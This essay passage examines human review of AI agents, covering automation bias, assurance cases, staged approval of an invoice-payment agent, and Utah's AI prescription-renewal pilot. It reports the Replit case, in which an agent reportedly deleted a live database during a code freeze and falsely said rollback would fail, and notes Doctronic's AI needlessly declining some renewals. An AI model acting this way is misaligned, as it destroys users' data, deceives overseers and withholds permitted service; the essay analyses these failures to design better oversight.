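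Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI's. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Reliance on AI isn't always this strong. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but it cites a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a mistake because of good advice in 29. Time pressure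 didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The direction of an error also affects whether people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with each answer marked right or wrong and a plainly incorrect grade of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the correct one if the 5 was attributed to an AI. When the work deserved a 2, the attribution made no difference. A clerk may likewise be slower to question an agent that wrongly withholds a payment than one that wrongly makes it.

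For lawyers, the evidence comes mainly from court records. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama attorney who learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again, and cited more invented cases at the end of the next sentence.

Software can help lawyers check citations, but it produces many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were right. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that such systems reliably catch citations to cases that don't exist, but not misrepresentations of real cases.

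### Tired reviewers and the threshold

Reviewers get worse at catching problems as requests accumulate. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Nearly all the requests they saw were harmless. Similarly, when an agent makes few mistakes, most of the work a checker rejects is correct.

The handover rule must account for errors the reviewer misses. If the clerk catches a share d of errors, reviewing an invoice with error probability p saves d × p × $2,000 on average and still costs $20. The review pays for itself only when p is above 20 / (d × 2,000).

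| Share of errors the clerk catches | Review pays for itself above | Wrong payments after review at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 17% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 20% | 19% |

The thresholds are higher because the review catches too few errors to be worth $20, not because the agent is safer to leave alone. The company should improve the review or keep the riskier invoices away from the agent. The testers' catch rates may not apply to a clerk who spends several minutes on each invoice, but the company can't assume a rate near 100% without measuring it.

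Sending more cases to the clerk can also let more errors through. Suppose a strict signal sends the clerk 100 invoices that contain 40 errors, and the clerk catches 80% of them, or 32. A more cautious signal sends 500 invoices that contain 48 errors. If the extra work lowers the catch rate to 60%, the clerk catches only about 29.

Warnings and incentives offer limited help. Scientific American describes an experiment at the Wharton School in which cash rewards and feedback on each answer reduced but did not eliminate people's deference to faulty AI. At Boston University, a warning that ChatGPT summarises sources inaccurately led students to check its summaries more often, but a warning about its mathematics had no significant effect.

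### When explanations help

Having the agent explain its decision can make a reviewer more confident without making errors easier to see. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that, in experiments, explanations can increase people's reliance on AI whether or not it is right, and that people rely on it more when its output is hard to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

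These findings fit together if reviewers weigh the effort of checking against the chance of finding an error. Suppose the agent writes that "the quantities on the invoice and the receipt match". The clerk still has to find and open the receipt to verify this, so the sentence saves no work and makes checking seem less necessary. If the screen instead shows the invoice's 40 units beside the receipt's 38, the clerk can see the mistake immediately.

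The main contrary evidence comes from radiology. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 improved doctors' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points more than its standard answers did. Perhaps the steps helped because doctors could easily compare them with the images. But average accuracy can rise even as doctors become more likely to accept a model's wrong answers.

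People reviewing an AI's answer may abandon their own correct one, even when the AI cites sources to make checking easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

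The harm occurred mostly when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Among doctors who had been right when the AI was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they saw no supporting source, but only 8 of 23 did if they thought a source supported the AI. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so those who were already wavering may have been more likely to see it. Trusting the sources was sensible on average, because the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most doctors found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others.

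A source that an AI selects to support its answer can be genuine and still mislead. An invoice agent could cite a real goods receipt for 40 units and leave out the later correction showing that two of them were rejected.

### What to show the reviewer

The review screen should therefore present evidence that could prove the agent wrong:

- The amounts, quantities and bank details, taken directly from the company's records and not from the agent's notes, with a program marking every difference.
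- Every document that the job required, including any the agent didn't open.
- The particular reason for the handover, such as a supplier's bank account that changed last week.

A signal of doubt for each case also seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one in a randomised trial with 72 doctors, who diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT that was deliberately wrong in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw both additions, it is unclear which one made the difference. Models also share many errors, so the light could be green when all three are wrong.

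Hiding the agent's decision until the clerk has made their own is a less certain remedy. Some earlier experiments found that it reduced overreliance, but it didn't help in the study of heart sounds. In the last stage, when every recommendation was wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that those who judged first came to doubt themselves faster than they doubted the AI. If so, a clerk needs something to check a first judgement against, such as the receipt.

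The clerk also needs the authority to stop a payment and enough time to use the evidence. To test the review, the company can plant wrong payments in the clerk's queue, as Anthropic's study did with commands, and count how many the clerk stops. If the clerk catches 90 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. The payment system must cancel any planted payment that the clerk approves.

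## The case for approving an agent for a particular job

An assurance case combines the evidence used to decide whether an agent may do a particular job. If the job is paying a particular company's invoices, the evidence might include the agent's test results, a proof about its monitor, and how often a clerk catches errors. The case states a claim about the job, gives the evidence for it, explains how the evidence supports the claim, and lists the doubts that would defeat the claim if they proved true. British regulators have required such documents, usually called "safety cases", from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms for decades.

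Engineers call these doubts defeaters. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University sorted them by whether they concern the claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a company claims that its agent rarely errs because it handled 3,000 test invoices correctly. A real invoice that the agent got wrong is evidence against the claim. A faulty answer key makes the test results unreliable. If the tests left out credit notes, which are part of the real work, the results could be accurate and the claim still false.

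### A case for the payment agent

The claim must state the agent's operating envelope, meaning the tasks, inputs and permissions for which the company approves it. Bensalem and colleagues borrow the idea from self-driving vehicles, whose safety guarantees hold only in specified conditions. Within the envelope, they also limit how much the agent may decide alone, which tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint. Al-Refai and colleagues add that a system must detect when it has left the envelope and switch to a safe fallback.

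For the payment agent, the envelope could be:

- Inputs: invoices of up to $5,000 from established suppliers, each with an order and a goods receipt. Credit notes and changed bank details go to a clerk.
- Permissions: the agent can read documents and propose payments. It can't edit the supplier list, the rules or the log.
- Run length: one invoice per run. Payments leave in a daily batch that the company can cancel until 5 p.m.

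The company then claims that, within this envelope, at most one payment in 1,000 is wrong and none goes to an account outside the approved list. At 10,000 payments a month, that means at most ten wrong payments, which would cost no more than $50,000. These figures are illustrative, but a company has to choose its own before it sees any results.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
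|---|---|---|
| The agent gets at most 2% of invoices wrong | A trial on 10,000 real invoices | The developer has since updated the model |
| Recomputation catches 90% of these errors | Errors from the trial and planted errors | The check uses amounts that the agent extracted |
| No payment exceeds $5,000 or goes to an unlisted account | A runtime monitor | A fraudster has changed the supplier list |
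| A clerk catches half of the remaining errors | Planted errors of the kinds that recomputation misses | The clerk sees the same wrong receipt as the agent |
| The company can cancel a wrong payment | Rehearsed cancellations | Nobody notices the error before 5 p.m. |
| The agent compares quantities and doesn't just trust familiar suppliers | Tests with altered receipts | The agent treats unusual invoices differently |

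Only the claim about the monitor can rest mainly on proof. Interpretability supports just the last claim, and written reasoning and probes are better at raising doubts about that claim than at confirming it.

### Working out the residual risk

Suppose the agent gets 200 of 10,000 payments wrong, an error rate of 2%. Recomputation catches 90% of the errors and leaves 20. A reviewer who catches half of those leaves 10 errors in 10,000 payments, which is exactly the tolerated rate of one in 1,000.

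Suppose instead that the reviewer can't see half of the 20 errors, perhaps because the warehouse entered the wrong quantity on the goods receipt. The reviewer catches half of the other ten, so 15 wrong payments remain and the claim fails. The agent, the recomputation check and the reviewer's skill on visible errors are the same in both cases, so the approval depends on how often the safeguards miss the same errors.

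The number of wrong payments that get through is

payments × agent's error rate × check's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on errors that the check missed.

The last factor is a conditional probability, and it is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second. Bensalem and colleagues combine layers of safeguards in the same way, without assuming that the layers fail independently. A company that knows only that its reviewer catches half of all 200 errors can't work out how many will get past both checks. The reviewer's 100 catches could include all, some or none of the 20 errors that recomputation missed, so between 0 and 20 errors could remain.

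The overlap also determines which extra safeguard is worth adding. The table compares a second reviewer with asking the warehouse to recount the goods. The second reviewer is assumed to catch half of the visible errors, independently of the first. The recount catches 80% of the hidden errors and none of the visible ones.

| Safeguards after recomputation | Wrong payments if all 20 errors are visible | Wrong payments if 10 are hidden |
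|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| One reviewer | 10 | 15 |
| Two reviewers with the same documents | 5 | 12.5 |
| One reviewer and a recount | 10 | 7 |

The company should test its reviewer with planted errors of the kinds that recomputation is known to miss, in the proportions found in the trial. If the reviewer catches 25 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 17% and 35%, which would be enough to reject the claim.

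### Which safeguard would have saved Replit's database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. By his account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, and told him a rollback could not restore it, although the rollback did work.

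Lemkin's instructions did not prevent the deletion, because the model could ignore them. With access only to a test copy of the database, it could not have deleted the live one, whatever it did. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases.

A runtime monitor could also have blocked the deletion if it recognised what the command would do. Some commands that update a database's structure remove tables as a side effect, so a rule that searches for the word "delete" would miss them. A request for approval would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands. Ordinary testing would have helped least, because an agent that rarely deletes a database can pass thousands of test runs.

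The rollback limited the damage, but Lemkin nearly didn't try it because the agent had told him it wouldn't work. A recovery plan should therefore never depend on what the agent says can be recovered. For the payment agent, a person has to rehearse cancelling a batch, and the bank login must belong to the payment system, where the agent can't access it.

### Approval in four stages

A company can gather the evidence for its case while limiting the damage the agent can do. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from isolated testing to real work. The payment agent could move through four stages.

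| Stage | Who decides | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Clerks pay as before, and the agent's proposals go nowhere | At most 175 errors in 10,000 proposals |
| Full review | The agent proposes, and a clerk approves every payment | At most 4 errors in 10,000 proposals that pass recomputation |
| Sampled review | The agent pays, and an auditor examines a random 10% | 3,000 sampled payments with no error, all on one version |
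| Unattended use | The agent pays, and the company audits a smaller sample | None |

With 175 errors in 10,000, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 2%. The condition for leaving full review is much stricter because the next stage, sampled review, still measures the error rate but removes most of the clerk's protection. A reviewer who checks a random 10% of payments and catches half of the errors in them would stop, on average, only one of the 20 wrong payments that pass recomputation.

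The agent in the example therefore has to stay under full review. Even if it halved its error rate to 1%, or the recomputation check caught 95% of errors, the system would only just meet the limit. An agent likely to pass has about two errors per 10,000 payments after recomputation. The company also has to count the errors that its clerks miss, for example by comparing its ledger with suppliers' statements. Likewise, if the auditor in the third stage catches only half of the errors, 3,000 payments with no detected errors rule out only error rates above 2 in 1,000.

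An agent saves little money while people review all its work, so companies are tempted to end full review early. At five minutes each, reviewing 10,000 invoices a month takes 833 hours, the work of about five full-time clerks.

The company also needs rules for withdrawing approval. A count of errors reacts slowly. Suppose the company suspends the agent if an auditor finds four or more errors in a month's sample of 1,000 payments. If the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000, that rule would suspend the agent in only about one month in seven. Some events should therefore end unattended use at once:

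- a payment to an unlisted account, or one that bypassed the monitor
- a new model or scaffold, which sends the agent back to the silent trial
- a change in the work, such as a new accounting system or a newly acquired subsidiary

Princeton's researchers also recommend retesting the agent at regular intervals and recording whether each incident was a failure of consistency, robustness, predictability or safety. These measures help only if someone can take over the work, because a company that has dismissed its five clerks can't withdraw the agent without leaving its suppliers unpaid.

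### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried a staged approval with patients. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there under an agreement that waives some state rules. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the AI asks patients about their medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. It then approves the renewal or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors.

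The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, narrowly limits what Doctronic's AI may do. The AI may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor.

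The agreement also sets three phases of review. By the rule of three, even a perfect record would support only modest claims.

| Phase | Review by doctors | Failure rate a perfect record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every decision for the first 250 patients, before the prescription is sent | Above 1.2% |
| 2 | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | Above 0.24%, counting both phases |
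| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

Other accounts give different thresholds from the agreement's. Fortune (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) report that the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines need review before they are sent. The agreement lists nine drug classes, so phase one could require 2,250 reviews instead of 250. That would help explain why the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, a delay reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The same article describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires review of every decision. The state can amend the plan in writing, so both differences may reflect later changes.

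In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic has publicly described this as 97% agreement with doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic.

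The 97% figure is generous. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. A renewal that the AI and the first doctor both approved by mistake counted as a success. But even when both doctors objected, the renewal might not have been harmful, since they may only have wanted more information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, lists no serious safety incidents and rates the reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. It also mentions weaknesses that outside testers found when they tried to misuse the system, and it has no robust evidence of benefits yet.

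Nonalgorithmic summarises later figures, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, for January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 renewals. If they reviewed only renewals that the AI completed, the disagreement rate is above 2%, about 20 times the one in 1,000 that the invoice company tolerates.

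The AI was also often too cautious. It declined to recommend 28% of renewals in the first five months, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the earlier reviews would have covered a different version of the system.

### What Utah's reviewers could not see

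The doctors in the pilot judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so they could miss whatever it missed. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that found no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Under the agreement, the AI asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests. A patient who misremembers can mislead both the AI and the reviewer, just as a wrong goods receipt misleads both the payment agent and the clerk.

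The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. That is good evidence about how the AI uses the information it has, but it can't show what information the AI lacks. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to health records, comparing the information the AI has with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The slides list improved record requirements and the removal of one drug.

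Doctors' organisations object to the plan to remove doctors' review of renewals. The American College of Physicians opposes any system that approves renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a doctor may notice during a renewal that the patient's condition has worsened. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after the agreement, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article notes that a patient harmed by an automated renewal may face the developer, a contracted doctor, a state agency and a pharmacy, with no one clearly answerable. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies.

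The case for the pilot is that slow renewals also harm patients, who stop taking their medicine when they can't get a prescription. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the early reviews and the automatic transfer of difficult cases to a doctor.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. That is a good defence of phase one, but it doesn't apply to phase three, in which doctors review at most a tenth of renewals.

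The agreement's greatest weakness as an assurance case is that it has no pass marks. It requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI agrees with doctors, among other things, but doesn't set a rate that is good enough. The department says that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two and that the state can cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Without a number, nobody can say in advance which result would count as a failure. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state began further health care pilots with outside evaluators in October. Outside evaluators can correct for a company's leniency towards its own product, but they still need a standard to judge it by.

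### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Doctronic's own doctors produced the pilot's first results, and a company that wants approval has an incentive to read its evidence favourably. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that assurance cases make this bias worse, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook the rest. She proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

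The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that the method can include Leveson's proposal. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein measure confidence by how many identified doubts the developer has eliminated, so a case that identifies no doubts provides no confidence. A company can also set its pass marks before testing and pay a separate team to find defeaters. In the payment example, someone who wanted to approve the agent could multiply 20 errors by the reviewer's 50% miss rate and stop at 10 missed errors, while a team trying to defeat the claim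 would ask which errors the reviewer can't see and might find the other five.

This only partly answers the objection. A team can list trivial doubts, answer all of them and still miss the important one. The reply also rests more on reasoning than on experiments. But a company that approves an agent without a written case still relies on assumptions about its safeguards, and outsiders cannot examine them.

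### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an assurance case, although it doesn't use the term. It places these duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems:

- Article 13, on transparency, requires instructions that tell users how accurate the system is, what its limits are and how to interpret its output.
- Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It also mentions automation bias by name.
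- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined beforehand. Utah's agreement has no such requirement.

None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. An amendment in force since July, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list does not include agents that pay a company's invoices. It also does not include agents that draft filings for a law firm, because the entry on justice concerns AI for courts.

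US law generally limits prescribing to licensed professionals, which is why Doctronic needed Utah's waiver. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and some experts believe that Doctronic's does. But Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. FDA guidance from 2024 lets developers of regulated devices get advance approval for specified changes to an AI model and for the tests each change must pass. A similar plan would help any company whose agent runs on a model that changes every few months.

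Existing duties in finance and law apply whether a person or an agent does the work. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, managers of companies listed in the US must assess their controls over financial reporting, including those on an agent's payments. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their users intended. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its claims. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI requires lawyers to review the AI's output as closely as the task demands.

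Aviation's standards are the strictest and the hardest for language models to meet. The Princeton researchers note that the software standard DO-178C calls for deterministic behaviour, meaning the same output under the same conditions. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with low-risk uses and treats systems that keep learning in service separately from those that stay fixed after training. In November 2025 the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed detailed guidance for AI that assists people or works alongside them, but the draft does not cover AI that acts without human supervision.
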